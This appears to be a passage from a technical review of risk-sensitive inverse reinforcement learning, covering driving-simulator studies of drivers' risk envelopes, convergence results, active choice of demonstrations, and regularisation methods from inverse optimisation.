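Driver 2 may really have overestimated how often the leader would brake. The instructions called the leader erratic and gave no probabilities, and a cautious person might prepare for more braking than the leader's record justified. In that case the envelope could be roughly right and the four errors ordinary variation in the driver's actions. The 22% improvement on new data supports this explanation but is also compatible with several of the others.

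The driver's behavior could also have changed between the training and test drives. Chen and colleagues mention that participants in their own simulator tended to change their driving style between runs to do better. They also acknowledge that people reassess risk as they watch the leader, whereas the model assumes a fixed envelope. If driver 2 became less worried about braking, an envelope that was right for the first drive would predict braking too early in the second.

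Driver 5 shows how hard it is to interpret an envelope psychologically. This driver braked early several times, which Singh and colleagues attribute to ambiguity about whether the leader would accelerate. It is unclear why someone who thinks deceleration very unlikely would brake to keep a safe distance. The fitted weights for this driver also differed greatly between RS-IRL and RN-IRL, so the envelope and the weights may have compensated for each other.

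Testing different kinds of situations would help separate such explanations. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe attitudes to risk with utility functions instead of envelopes. They find that demonstrations only partly identify a person's utility function, and that using several environments reduces this problem. The simulator study had one environment and one task.

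### Were the errors harmless?

Singh and colleagues point out that all four errors occurred when the cars were five to six car-lengths apart. When driver 2 came within four car-lengths, RS-IRL correctly predicted braking, with a probability of about 0.89. RN-IRL spread its probability over many sequences, and the ones it rated most likely brought the cars even closer together. They conclude that RS-IRL does worse than RN-IRL only at stages where the risk is low.

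This is an important point in favour of RS-IRL, since a robot most needs accurate predictions when a collision is possible. However, the evidence comes from a few segments of one drive, which the authors examined after seeing the results. A breakdown of the errors by distance for all ten drivers would be more convincing.

A prediction error can also matter when driver 2 and the leader are in no danger of colliding. Suppose a self-driving car in the next lane predicts that driver 2 will brake, so it starts to move into the gap. If driver 2 keeps going or accelerates, the self-driving car has less room than predicted.

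### The earlier experiment with a joystick

Majumdar and colleagues had used a simpler version of the game, in which ten participants controlled the car following the leader with a joystick. The leader normally drove at 20 metres per second and chose a manoeuvre every two seconds. It kept its speed with probability 0.65, moved to one side with probability 0.2 and to the other with probability 0.1. It sped up by 5 metres per second or slowed down by 7.5, each with probability 0.025. A bar on the screen counted down to the next manoeuvre.

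Majumdar and colleagues estimated the envelopes by elimination, training on one minute of driving and testing on another. The table shows the average error in the predicted distance along the road. The drivers are numbered separately from those in the later study.

| Driver | RS-IRL | RN-IRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
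| 7 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 5.7 |

RS-IRL had a lower error than RN-IRL for eight of the ten drivers, but its error for driver 9 was about twice as high. Including driver 9 raises RS-IRL's average error from 5.2 to 5.9. RN-IRL's average is 6.0 with or without driver 9.

The errors in the table are summed over a two-second period. For driver 9, they correspond to a typical error at any given moment of about 2.5 metres with RS-IRL and 1.2 metres with RN-IRL. The estimated envelope covered almost the whole simplex, so the model represented this driver as preparing for nearly the worst case. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the model may have needed more training data for this driver. They obtained the RN-IRL predictions by replacing the risk measure with the expected cost, so the envelope is the likely source of the difference in error.

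This fault differs from the one in the simulator study. Elimination never enlarges a set, so chance variation in driver 9's actions could not have made it too large. The cuts removed too little, which can easily happen with five possible manoeuvres. Driver 8, described as risk-neutral, may show a milder form of the same problem, since RS-IRL did slightly worse than RN-IRL for that driver too.

### Misjudging how hard the leader brakes

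Driver 1 in the joystick experiment was highly risk-averse and dropped far back just before each new manoeuvre. RS-IRL predicted this driver better than RN-IRL did, but it still tended to predict too short a distance to the leader. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that the driver overestimated how much the leader would slow down. Their model assumes that drivers know the exact size of each manoeuvre, but the leader had only a 0.025 probability of slowing down at each one, which gives a 47% chance that it never does so in 30 manoeuvres.

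The car-following example shows how such a mistake would affect a learned set. Suppose the follower still has the envelope [0.2, 0.4] but expects harder braking, for which the ideal gap is 8 instead of 6. In situation A, the follower then keeps a gap of 2 + 6 × 0.4 = 4.4. In situation B, it keeps a gap of about 3.33, where the outcome is equally bad with or without braking. An observer who still assumes an ideal gap of 6 infers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.33, which give the envelope [0.33, 0.6]. This set is higher and wider than the true one, and it excludes the nominal probability of 0.3.

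If the follower's upper end were 0.75, the gap in A would be 6.5. The observer's model cannot predict a gap above 6 even if braking is certain, so it would underestimate the gap however much data it had. Majumdar and colleagues suggest adding an imaginary manoeuvre in which the leader slows down even more. This would let the model represent the driver's fear, but the observer would have to guess the manoeuvre's severity.

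The same mistake could have produced the cautious driver's envelope in the simulator, which was also wide and shifted towards deceleration, and did not contain the true probability. It is less likely in this case, because the leader decelerated in about 30% of its manoeuvres, so the driver had many chances to learn how hard it braked. Singh and colleagues do not discuss this possibility for that driver.

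### Later use of the experiments

Singh and colleagues made their data and code public, so other researchers could test several of these explanations without recruiting new drivers. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the simulator study or a reanalysis of its recordings. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the study, and *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* reuses its game but not its human data. Chen and colleagues built a new car-following task in a different simulator, with three manoeuvres instead of four, to study which demonstrations an observer should collect.

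## How additional demonstrations change the learned set

After the driving experiments, the researchers suggested that more training data might help with the joystick driver whose set covered almost the whole simplex and the cautious driver who stayed six car-lengths behind. But extra demonstrations narrow a set only if they add information that earlier ones did not, so their effect depends on which situations the observer sees.

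### What elimination converges to

Singh and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for elimination with known costs. It concerns a closed, bounded and convex region of situations and makes these assumptions:

- The demonstrations contain no errors and come arbitrarily close to every situation in the region.
- The cost is strictly convex in the action, so each situation has a single best action.
- The cost changes continuously from one situation to the next.
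- For each outcome, only a bounded range of actions keeps the cost below any given level.

Let P∞ be the set that remains after infinitely many cuts. The theorem states that P∞ and the true envelope P lead to the same action in every situation in the region. The proof has three steps:

1. Each updated set reproduces the action that the observer has just seen. The linear program finds a distribution v̄ under which that action, u*, has the lowest expected cost. The cut keeps v̄ and removes every distribution under which u* would cost more. Any other action costs at least as much as u* under v̄, so its risk is at least as high.
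2. Every set contains the next one, so the sets close in on P∞.
3. For any situation x in the region, the observer can pick demonstrations from situations closer and closer to x. In each of them, the set at that stage predicts the demonstrator's action. As the situations approach x, the predicted actions approach what P∞ predicts at x, and the demonstrated actions approach what the demonstrator would do at x. The two must therefore be equal.

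In the first step, the observer must search only the current set, because an earlier cut may already have removed a distribution found by searching the whole simplex. Singh and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for non-convex costs.

P∞ can be much larger than P, even though the theorem guarantees equal predictions. In the version of situation A where the leader can also accelerate and the follower rules this out, the set learned from one demonstration allows a braking probability of up to 0.78, although the true maximum is 0.4. This set still correctly predicts a gap of exactly 3.6 in A.

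If the added cost of braking is 30 instead of 20, the same set predicts a gap of 4.19, while the follower still keeps 3.6. If the observer then watches the follower at every added cost from 20 to 100, the remaining set predicts 3.6 at all of them, as the theorem guarantees, but it still allows a braking probability of up to 0.64. One distribution in the set gives braking a probability of 0.6 and accelerating 0.4. It also makes 3.6 the best gap, so none of these demonstrations can remove it. In situation B, which lies outside the region, the set predicts a gap of 2 instead of 2.8.

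The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so an observer cannot use it to work out how many demonstrations are enough. Coming close to every situation can take a very large number of demonstrations. With ten state variables, trying every combination of ten values for each would mean ten billion situations.

### Learning curves in simulation

Far fewer demonstrations were enough in simulation. Singh and colleagues tested elimination on a linear-quadratic system, in which the next state depends linearly on the current state and the action, and the cost is quadratic. The system had ten state dimensions, five control dimensions and three possible outcomes. They randomly generated the dynamics, starting states and demonstrator's envelope. The estimated set was close to the true envelope after about 20 demonstrations. The prediction error on 30 separate test demonstrations was low after about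 10, so here too the predictions became accurate before the set did.

The simulation's design helps explain the speed. Each action has five components, which give five slope equations, and the three probabilities sum to one, which leaves only two unknowns. The equations therefore normally determine v̄ completely, and each cut touches the true envelope. The car-following example with three outcomes has only one slope equation for two unknowns, so its cuts are loose. The figures of 10 and 20 are not a guide to real driving, where actions are also noisy and the observer does not know the costs.

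When the same system has unknown costs and three cost features, the observer has to estimate nine products of weights and probabilities. These sum to one, which leaves eight unknowns for five slope equations, so the cuts can be loose again. Singh and colleagues show a close match to the true envelope after 200 demonstrations but do not say how many were necessary.

### Why the number of demonstrations is a poor measure

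Suppose an observer of the car-following example sees situation A most of the time and situation B in one of every twenty demonstrations on average. If actions are error-free, every demonstration in A after the first is redundant. The observer waits 20 demonstrations on average for the first one in B, and there is a 13% chance that 40 demonstrations include none in B. An observer who could choose the situations would need only two demonstrations.

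Chen and colleagues simulated a run of elimination with three outcomes. The demonstrations at steps 10 and 29 narrowed the set, while those at steps 31 and 47 produced cuts that removed nothing. They also found that convergence speed varied a good deal between runs because some happened to include many redundant demonstrations.

### Choosing the next disturbance

Chen and colleagues propose that the robot should choose the uncertain event the person has to respond to, which they call a disturbance. In car-following, the disturbance is the leader's next manoeuvre, which a robot can choose if it drives the leading car.

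Their rule relies on a geometric fact about the cuts. The direction of a cut depends only on the costs of the different outcomes at the demonstrated action, while the linear program determines how far in the cut goes. The robot can therefore estimate the direction of a future cut without solving the linear program. For each possible disturbance j, it works out the resulting situation, samples actions at random from everything the person could do, and computes the direction d′ of the cut that each action would produce. The score of the disturbance is

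U(j) = −Σ_k E[cos(d_k, d′)],

where the sum covers the directions d_k of all earlier cuts that narrowed the set. The cosine is 1 for two cuts in the same direction, 0 for cuts at right angles and −1 for cuts in opposite directions. A disturbance therefore scores highly if its cuts would point away from those already made. The robot then picks disturbance j with probability

exp(U(j)) / Σ_i exp(U(i)).

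In the two-outcome example, a cut in A and a cut in B point in opposite directions. If the observer has seen only A, A scores −1 and B scores 1, so the rule picks B with 88% probability. After both cuts, A and B score the same.

The rule considers the direction of a cut but not its depth. In the example where the leader can accelerate, the cut at an added cost of 100 has almost the same direction as the cut at 20 (the cosine is 0.93), so the rule would treat it as nearly redundant. But the cut at 100 lowers the largest permitted probability of braking from 0.78 to 0.64. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an observer generally cannot tell which parts of the boundary are already exact.

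The rule was tested on six randomly generated pairs of a system and a demonstrator, with the same dimensions as in the earlier simulation. For each pair, elimination ran for 30 episodes with random disturbances and 30 with the rule. Each episode had 100 steps, and prediction errors were measured on 200 separate state-action pairs. With the rule, the error fell faster and varied less between episodes. Random disturbances sometimes reduced the error just as quickly, so the rule's main benefit was avoiding slow episodes.

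This is good evidence that the rule works when demonstrators make no errors and the costs are known, but it does not cover noisy actions, which make hard cuts worse as data accumulate.

### The CARLA driving trial

Chen and colleagues also tried the method with people in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The leader chose every four seconds whether to keep its speed, accelerate or decelerate. Each participant drove one continuous episode of 80 four-second stages.

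The leader chose its manoeuvres at random with fixed probabilities, so the rule never controlled it. The researchers calculated afterwards which manoeuvres the rule would have favoured at the stages that narrowed the set. They did not compare drives with and without the rule, because participants tended to change their driving style between drives.

Chen and colleagues' main example is stage 25 of one participant's drive, which produced the most important cut in the episode. The participant kept driving fast even though the gap between the cars had been closing rapidly for about four seconds, which suggests that the participant thought the leader was unlikely to slow down. The rule would have given acceleration a probability of 0.42 at that point, and Chen and colleagues count this as support for the rule.

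The support is weak because the fixed probability of acceleration was already about 0.4. (The paper gives the three probabilities as 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to 1.1, so at least one is a misprint.) The trial shows that the rule can favour a manoeuvre that turned out to be informative, but not that a robot using the rule would have learned the envelope from fewer demonstrations or predicted the driver better.

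Using the rule on a real driver could also change the envelope being measured. If the leader brakes more often because braking is informative, the driver may come to expect more braking.

### Asking questions about risk

An observer who can design the situations freely can use them as questions. Cheng and colleagues do this for risk preferences, with a robotic financial adviser in mind. In each round of their simplest version, the observer offers two options with stated probabilities of three possible costs, and the person picks one. Three costs are necessary because with only two, everyone who prefers lower costs would pick the option with the smaller chance of the higher cost, regardless of how risk-averse they are.

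The observer judges each candidate on its finite list by its regret. For one answer, this is the risk of the option the person picked minus the lowest risk on offer, both calculated with that candidate's cost function and risk measure. After N answers, each candidate has a weight proportional to

exp(−k × total regret over the N answers).

A candidate that would have given all the same answers has no regret and keeps its full weight. With k = 4, the value in the main experiments, a total regret of 1 multiplies a candidate's weight by about 0.02. A single odd answer therefore reduces a candidate's weight, whereas a hard cut would eliminate the candidate.

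Cheng and colleagues prove that, with random questions, the weight of the true candidate approaches 1 as the number of questions grows. In a simulation with 36 candidates, this took up to 5,000 questions. The weight rose much faster when the observer chose questions on which the leading candidates disagreed most strongly. By comparison, six yes-or-no answers from an error-free person could be enough to identify one of 36 candidates, if suitable questions existed.

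They also prove that, if the costs are known, a single question can identify any candidate on the list. For 36 candidates, that question would have 36 options and 73 possible costs, which no real person could compare reliably. The simulated people always chose the best option, but Cheng and colleagues note that real people could make mistakes when given many options.

The method also has a narrower scope than the driving studies. The person knows the probabilities, so the answers reveal their attitude to risk but not to ambiguity. Someone could answer as a risk-neutral person would and still be very cautious when following a leader whose habits they do not know.

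### Which observations matter for a decision

An observer often wants a set in order to make a decision, and many of the set's details may not affect that decision. Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study this for linear programs with unknown costs in *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty*. They prove that, under mild conditions, a collection of measurements is sufficient to find the best decision if and only if the measurements and the decision-maker's prior knowledge together cover every direction of change in the costs that could alter that decision.

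In one example, a city wants to build the cheapest subway line between two points and can pay engineers to study the cost of individual sections. If the initial estimates are accurate to within 7%, the city needs to study only a small loop of sections, where two routes compete. In another, an employer wants to hire 20 of 100 applicants. The number of interviews needed rises from 8 to 52 as the applicants' records become less reliable.

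Bennouna and colleagues distinguish their problem from inverse optimisation because they choose the observations instead of being given them. Their theorem does not apply directly to risk envelopes, but the same reasoning does. Suppose an observer has seen the follower only in A and so knows that the gap in B is between 2 and 3.6. A self-driving car that needs a gap of 4 should not merge in B, whatever the lower end of the envelope is, so a demonstration there would not change the decision. For a car that needs a gap of 3, whether merging is safe depends on the lower end.

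Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environment in which an expert demonstrates a task. They estimate rewards rather than risk envelopes. In a simulation with 100 mazes, choosing the most informative maze each time worked as well after 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in rotation did after 100. The method often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. These mazes were informative because the expert wandered about evenly, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally rewarding.

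*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how flaws in an earlier rule for choosing demonstrations can prevent learning altogether. It proposes a rule that selects the demonstrations most likely to show whether the resulting behaviour will be good enough, and gives a guarantee that allows for imperfect demonstrators.

### When more data does not help

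More demonstrations from the same environments cannot make up for a lack of variety among those environments. Villin and colleagues derive a two-part bound on the error in a new environment. The first part shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and it does not change with the number of demonstrations.

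Lazzati and Metelli find a similar limit for attitudes to risk. They construct cases in which two utility functions perfectly explain a person's behaviour in one environment but share no best course of action once the probabilities or rewards change. They also prove that seeing the person's best behaviour in every possible environment would identify the utility function uniquely, though real data cover only some of those environments.

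Driving demonstrations can lack variety because of the driver as well as the task. Another hour with a driver who always stays far behind the car ahead would add few close encounters, but a lead car that deliberately let the gap shrink could produce some within minutes.

Misspecification is another problem that more data cannot solve. Cheng and colleagues simulated a person whose CVaR parameter was 0.24, while the nearest values on the observer's list were 0.22 and 0.26. With well-chosen questions, the observer eventually became confident in one of these two values. The error was small because the values on the list were closely spaced. But the observer's growing confidence did not indicate that the true value was missing, and it would not do so even if the list were much worse.

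More data can also mislead if the person's attitude to risk changes. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at each point of a five-step task with monetary rewards. Ten made choices that depended on how much they had already earned. A coherent risk measure cannot reproduce this if the person reassesses the risk at each step, because it is translation invariant, so a fixed sum already earned does not change which option is best. An envelope fitted to such a person's choices would mix different attitudes to risk.

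Suppose the follower in A intends a gap of 3.6 during the first half of the recordings, then becomes risk-neutral and intends 3.2. A likelihood fit to all the data approaches a gap of 3.4, and adding recordings in the same proportions only makes the fit converge more tightly on this wrong value. If the follower's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, as before, and each half contains more than two demonstrations, the observer would on average predict future gaps better by discarding the first half. In practice, the observer does not know when the change happened. Keeping too much old data preserves the bias, while keeping only the latest few demonstrations makes overfitting more likely.

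## Regularisation: restricting or penalising the learned set

An observer who can't get more or better demonstrations can still use regularisation, which restricts or penalises the fit to limit how much the few they have can change the learned set. None of the three studies that learned envelopes from driving tested a regulariser, so the evidence comes from related problems, mainly in inverse optimisation.

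Chan and colleagues give a general form for a penalised fit:

minimise κh(θ) + (1/N) Σ loss_i(θ).

Here θ contains the numbers to estimate, and loss_i measures how badly they fit decision i. The function h is the penalty, and κ is its weight. In classical inverse optimisation, h is usually the distance between θ and an earlier estimate. For an envelope, θ would contain the offsets and perhaps the cost weights.

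The phrase "regularised IRL" usually refers to a penalty on the demonstrator's policy, the rule that gives each action its probability, rather than on the learned set. One example is maximum entropy IRL, the starting point for *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025). Among all policies that match the average features of the demonstrations, it selects the one with the highest entropy, or randomness. The Boltzmann rule in the driving fit also makes predicted actions random, but it adds no restriction on the eight offsets.

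### Pulling the estimate towards a reference set

In situation B of the car-following example, each demonstration implies a probability q_i for the lower end of the follower's envelope. The true lower end is 0.2, and the implied probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose the observer chooses the lower end a that minimises

Σ (q_i − a)² + λ(a − r)²,

where r is the lower end of a reference set. The solution is a weighted average:

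a = (n × mean of the q_i + λr) / (n + λ).

With λ = 1, the reference counts as much as one extra demonstration. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the distance from r to the true value, the expected squared error is (nσ² + λ²d²)/(n + λ)². The first term comes from noise, which the pull towards r reduces, and the second comes from the bias that the pull introduces.

The table compares three estimates, using λ = 1 for the two with a pull. The nominal probability of braking is 0.3, and the lowest probability the whole simplex allows is 0.

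| Demonstrations in B | No pull | Pull towards 0.3 | Pull towards 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 | 0.0032 |
| 16 | 0.00063 | 0.00059 | 0.00069 |

With one demonstration, pulling towards the nominal probability halves the error, while pulling towards 0 increases it by a quarter. With sixteen demonstrations, the choice between the two has little effect on the error.

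The result also depends on the follower. The CVaR follower from the earlier example has a lower end of 0.07, so with one demonstration the pull towards 0.3 raises the error to 0.016 and the pull towards 0 reduces it to 0.0036. No reference suits every follower, and an observer would need to know a good deal about a particular follower's envelope to choose a suitable one.

A weak pull is safer than a strong one. The best strength is λ = σ²/d², but d depends on the unknown true value. Here the best strength is 1 for the reference at 0.3 and 0.25 for the reference at 0. The table's results favour the nominal reference because they use λ = 1, its best strength. At λ = 0.25, even the pull towards 0 reduces the original follower's error for one demonstration from 0.0100 to 0.0080.

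The formula from Chan and colleagues divides the total loss by N, so a fixed κ corresponds to a λ that grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and the bias never goes away. If the observer wants the data to eventually outweigh the regularisation, κ has to shrink as demonstrations accumulate.

A reference also determines the parts of the set that no demonstration constrains. If the observer has seen only situation A, the formula gives a lower end of exactly r. This value is no better supported than the starting value that a likelihood fit without a penalty would leave unchanged.

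Pulling both ends towards the nominal probability makes the follower look less cautious. With one demonstration in each situation and λ = 1, the average estimate is [0.25, 0.35] instead of [0.2, 0.4], and the average predicted gap in B is 3.0 instead of 2.8. A self-driving car that needs a gap of 2.9 would then expect more room than it gets. Pulling towards the whole simplex exaggerates caution instead, and can produce a much larger error. For the upper end, whose true value is 0.4, pulling towards 1 gives an expected squared error of 0.0925, over nine times the error without a pull.

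In the simulator study, the fitted probability that the leader would decelerate ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85 for the driver who stayed six car-lengths behind. A penalty on width alone would narrow this range without necessarily moving it towards the leader's true probability of 0.3. Pulling the limits halfway to the nominal distribution would move them to about 0.4 and 0.58. That would help if the fitted range resulted from chance events in the minute of training data, but it would do harm if the driver really did expect more braking.

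### Evidence on reference penalties

The closest published method to a penalised envelope comes from Li (2016), in *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions*. It looks for a risk function that makes every observed decision optimal while staying as close as possible to a reference risk function:

minimise ‖ρ − ρ_ref‖, subject to each observed decision minimising ρ over the options available at the time.

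The norm is the largest difference between the two functions over all possible uncertain costs. The search covers all convex risk functions, a wider class than the coherent ones, without assuming a formula such as CVaR. The observer can also add answers to questions of the form "which of these two gambles do you prefer?". Li proves that, for many reference functions, the problem reduces to a finite convex programme, which a computer can solve reliably.

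However, this norm has a drawback for learning envelopes. Suppose the reference is risk-neutral, with a braking probability of exactly 0.3, and the follower's true envelope is [0.2, 0.4]. For a gamble that costs 1 if the leader brakes and nothing otherwise, the two risk figures differ by 0.1. If the cost is 1,000, they differ by 100, and there is no upper limit. Any change to the envelope therefore counts as an infinite deviation. Li's proof uses this fact to show that the solution never includes a distribution outside the reference set. The method can only attach a charge c(q) to each distribution q within that set, so that

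ρ(Z) = max over q in P of (E_q[Z] − c(q)).

A coherent measure has no such charges. A risk-neutral reference set contains a single distribution, so the method could not learn any caution from it. To penalise changes in the envelope itself, the observer should compare risk figures only over gambles of limited size. If the two costs of a gamble differ by at most 1, the largest difference between the risk figures for two intervals is the larger of two distances, the one between their lower ends and the one between their upper ends.

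Li tested the method on a simulated fund manager who sees one portfolio chosen by a client and has a rough guess at the client's attitude to risk (the reference). Each of the 5,000 runs used five assets and 30 days of returns, and Li evaluated the portfolios on the next 30 days. For the least risk-averse client, the portfolio based on the reference alone had a true risk of −9.56 percentage points (lower is better). The portfolio from the learned risk function had −11.48 and the one based on the client's true risk function had −12.14, so one observed decision closed about three quarters of the gap.

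The results with real share prices were less clear. For a more risk-averse client, the reference portfolio had a risk of 0.24 points on the later data, compared with 0.34 for the learned function and 0.37 for the true one. In a few simulated cases the learned function did better than both alternatives, and Li conjectures that combining two sources of information gives some protection against overfitting. The experiments can't confirm this, because they include no fit to the observed portfolio without the reference. Even a manager who knew the client's risk function perfectly could choose a portfolio overfitted to 30 days of returns, which is a different problem from overfitting the risk function to a few decisions.

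Ueta, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse-Optimization-Based Uncertainty Set for Robust Linear Optimization*, tested the choice of reference more directly. They simulated decisions that depended on 150 unknown costs, then looked at the costs that explained those decisions exactly and selected the ones closest to a reference. One reference was the true costs with a small error added, and the other gave every cost the same value. They found that the quality of later decisions was "highly dependent" on this choice.

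As an alternative, they kept every cost vector that explained the decisions and chose new actions by their worst case over all of these vectors. This gave smaller worst errors and less variation than the uninformative reference, especially with few observations. The method is a cautious way to make decisions when no good reference is available, but its set describes the observer's uncertainty, not the demonstrator's envelope.

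### Fitting a single radius

The observer can also allow the ambiguity set fewer possible shapes. *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) leaves only one number unknown, the set's radius ε. The decision-maker is a power-grid operator who guards against every distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the one in past data. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into another, where each movement is measured as the amount moved times how far it moves. The observer infers ε from the operator's schedule.

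In the car-following example, if braking and not braking are one unit apart, a ball of radius ε around the nominal probability is the interval [0.3 − ε, 0.3 + ε]. A demonstration in A now helps determine the lower end as well as the upper one. With n demonstrations in each situation, the expected squared error of each end is σ²/(2n), half what it would be if the observer fitted the two ends separately.

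The saving relies on an assumption that the data may not be able to test. After one error-free demonstration in A, a ball gives the envelope [0.2, 0.4], while the CVaR family gives [0.07, 0.4]. Both families have one free parameter and fit the demonstration perfectly, so the lower end of the envelope comes from the observer's choice of family.

Li and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true radius if and only if two conditions hold:

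- The operator's ball does not already contain every possible distribution.
- The operator's safety constraint is binding, so that a larger radius would have changed the decision.

In a small test network, the method recovered radii from 0 to 0.2 exactly. At a radius of about 0.4, the ball contained everything, and the method returned 100, the highest value the researchers had allowed. It also failed when the operator had 15 or fewer historical records. Tripling the capacity of the power lines made it fail too, because the safety constraint no longer mattered. In a model of New York's grid, it recovered the radius in all 48 hourly runs.

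These results are strong, but they come from an easy version of the problem, in which the simulated decisions were exactly optimal and the observer knew the costs and had the same historical records as the operator. An observer of drivers doesn't know which probabilities a driver places at the centre of the ball.

Li and colleagues suggest slack variables for noisy decisions but do not test them. They recommend taking the smallest radius when observed decisions imply different radii. This makes sense for exact decisions, because a non-binding constraint can only make the inferred radius too large. With noisy decisions, taking the smallest would keep the most extreme error, as elimination does.

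A ball around the nominal distribution also cannot represent a displaced envelope. If all manoeuvres are one unit apart, the ball needs a radius of at least 0.55 to include a deceleration probability of 0.85 when the nominal value is 0.3. A ball that large also contains distributions in which the leader never decelerates, which the fit for the cautious driver in the simulator excluded.

### Intervals, budgets and corners

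Other restrictions leave several numbers to be learned. *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters* (Chan and Kaw, 2018) considers a planner whose constraints must hold for all coefficient values in the intervals [a − α, a + α], and infers the half-widths α from one decision. It also covers budget sets, in which only a limited number of coefficients can take extreme values at once. These are sets of parameter values rather than probability distributions, but the restriction works in the same way.

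One of their motivations is radiotherapy. A treatment plan may look worse than necessary to an observer who ignores that the planner allowed for the patient's breathing or slight misplacement. Once the observer adds intervals for these uncertainties, the same plan may be optimal.

When several sets of half-widths explain the decision, Chan and Kaw choose the one that minimises Σ ξ_i‖α_i − α_i,prior‖, where the weight ξ_i sets how strongly constraint i is held to its prior value. This combines a restricted family of sets with a penalty for moving away from the prior values. In a similar example with three ordinary constraints, the method changes one constraint and leaves the other two at their prior values, so the observer should not treat those two values as findings about the planner. Chan and Kaw prove that the problems can be solved efficiently and illustrate them with small examples,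 but they do not test predictions from noisy decisions.

Another option is to limit the number of corners of the envelope, which also keeps its VC dimension finite. This restriction is easiest to understand through the envelope's support function, which gives the highest value that each weighted sum of coordinates takes within the envelope. By the representation theorem, a coherent risk measure is the support function of its envelope, with costs as the weights. In the car-following example, a gamble that costs 1 if the leader brakes has a risk of 0.4, and a gamble that pays 1 if the leader brakes has a risk of −0.2, so the interval for the probability of braking runs from 0.2 to 0.4.

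If a person could report noisy risk figures for many gambles, the observer could fit the envelope whose support function came closest to those figures. A set with a free corner for every gamble could fit much of the noise, which limiting the set to three or four corners would prevent. IRL is harder because the observer has no risk figures, so evidence that a restriction works for fitting support functions would not establish that it works for learning from drivers' demonstrations.

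Limiting the number of corners does not always reduce the number of free parameters. With four manoeuvres, each corner has three free coordinates, so an envelope with four corners has 12, compared with the eight offsets in the driving study. Limiting corners would mainly be useful for a driver whose envelope has slanted faces that cannot be represented by separate limits on each probability.

### Law invariance

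A risk measure is law-invariant if it assigns the same value to any two gambles with the same probability distribution of costs. Expected cost and CVaR are both law-invariant. Li regards law invariance as fairly generally applicable, and it is natural when the observer can estimate the distribution of costs but not which event leads to which cost.

In the simulator, the leader did nothing, accelerated or decelerated, each with probability 0.3. A gamble that costs 10 if the leader accelerates therefore has the same distribution as one that costs 10 if the leader decelerates. Under law invariance, the two gambles have equal risk, and swapping any two of these manoeuvres must leave the envelope unchanged. The three manoeuvres would then share one lower and one upper limit, which reduces the free offsets from eight to four.

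This restriction would strongly protect against learning asymmetries that arise by chance in a minute of driving. It would also rule out the fitted envelopes of drivers 2 and 5, who appeared to treat acceleration and deceleration in opposite ways. If those differences were real, the restriction would cause misspecification.

Ellsberg's urns also cast doubt on law invariance. Under law invariance, someone who considers red and black equally likely in both urns should be indifferent between the known and the unknown urn, but most of the people Ellsberg asked were not. Law invariance therefore excludes a kind of behaviour that ambiguity sets are supposed to describe. It is more suitable for a person who knows the probabilities than for a driver who has to guess them.

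### Making the fit robust to errors in the data

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues describe their method as a way to combat overfitting. They leave the family of models unchanged but make the fit allow for the possibility that the training data are unrepresentative. The observer places a Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the recorded pairs of situations and actions, and then solves

minimise over θ of max over Q in the ball of risk_Q(loss of θ).

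The ball is the observer's ambiguity set and contains possible distributions of future data. The demonstrator's envelope would instead be part of θ. When ε = 0, the method is an ordinary fit.

If the ball is large enough, it contains the true distribution of future data with a chosen probability, such as 95%. When it does, the worst loss over the ball is at least as high as the loss under the true distribution. The worst loss, which the observer has minimised, is therefore an upper limit on the fitted model's future risk with the chosen probability.

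The required radius can shrink very slowly as the number of demonstrations, N, grows. In the version of the method for linear costs, it falls roughly as N^(−1/k), where k is the number of values that describe a situation and action together, if k is above two. When k is ten, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data. The formula also contains constants that the observer would have to know, and the proof assumes independent demonstrations.

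In experiments, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore chose the radius by cross-validation. They simulated people with linear cost functions whose recorded decisions were slightly suboptimal, and predicted the optimal decisions from ten recorded ones. They compared their method with an existing one that fits first-order optimality conditions. The two methods have the same loss when costs are linear, so the difference in results comes from the radius. The table gives averages over 100 simulated problems, and lower values are better.

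| Size of problem | Measure | Ordinary fit | Robust fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 decision variables, 10 signals | Excess cost under the fitted model | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 10 decision variables, 10 signals | Squared distance to the true decision | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 50 decision variables, 50 signals | Excess cost under the fitted model | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 50 decision variables, 50 signals | Squared distance to the true decision | 1.4 | 1.4 |

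This is the best evidence in this literature that regularisation can help with very few decisions, but the gains are modest, and in the larger problem the predicted decisions were no closer to the true ones. Both methods also searched only a small region around a nominal cost vector, and the researchers had made sure that this region contained the true cost vector. A second experiment tested how well the methods predicted people's imperfect decisions instead of the ideal ones. The robust method, now with a loss that tolerated a known amount of suboptimality, again had the lower excess cost, but the ordinary fit usually predicted the decisions slightly better.

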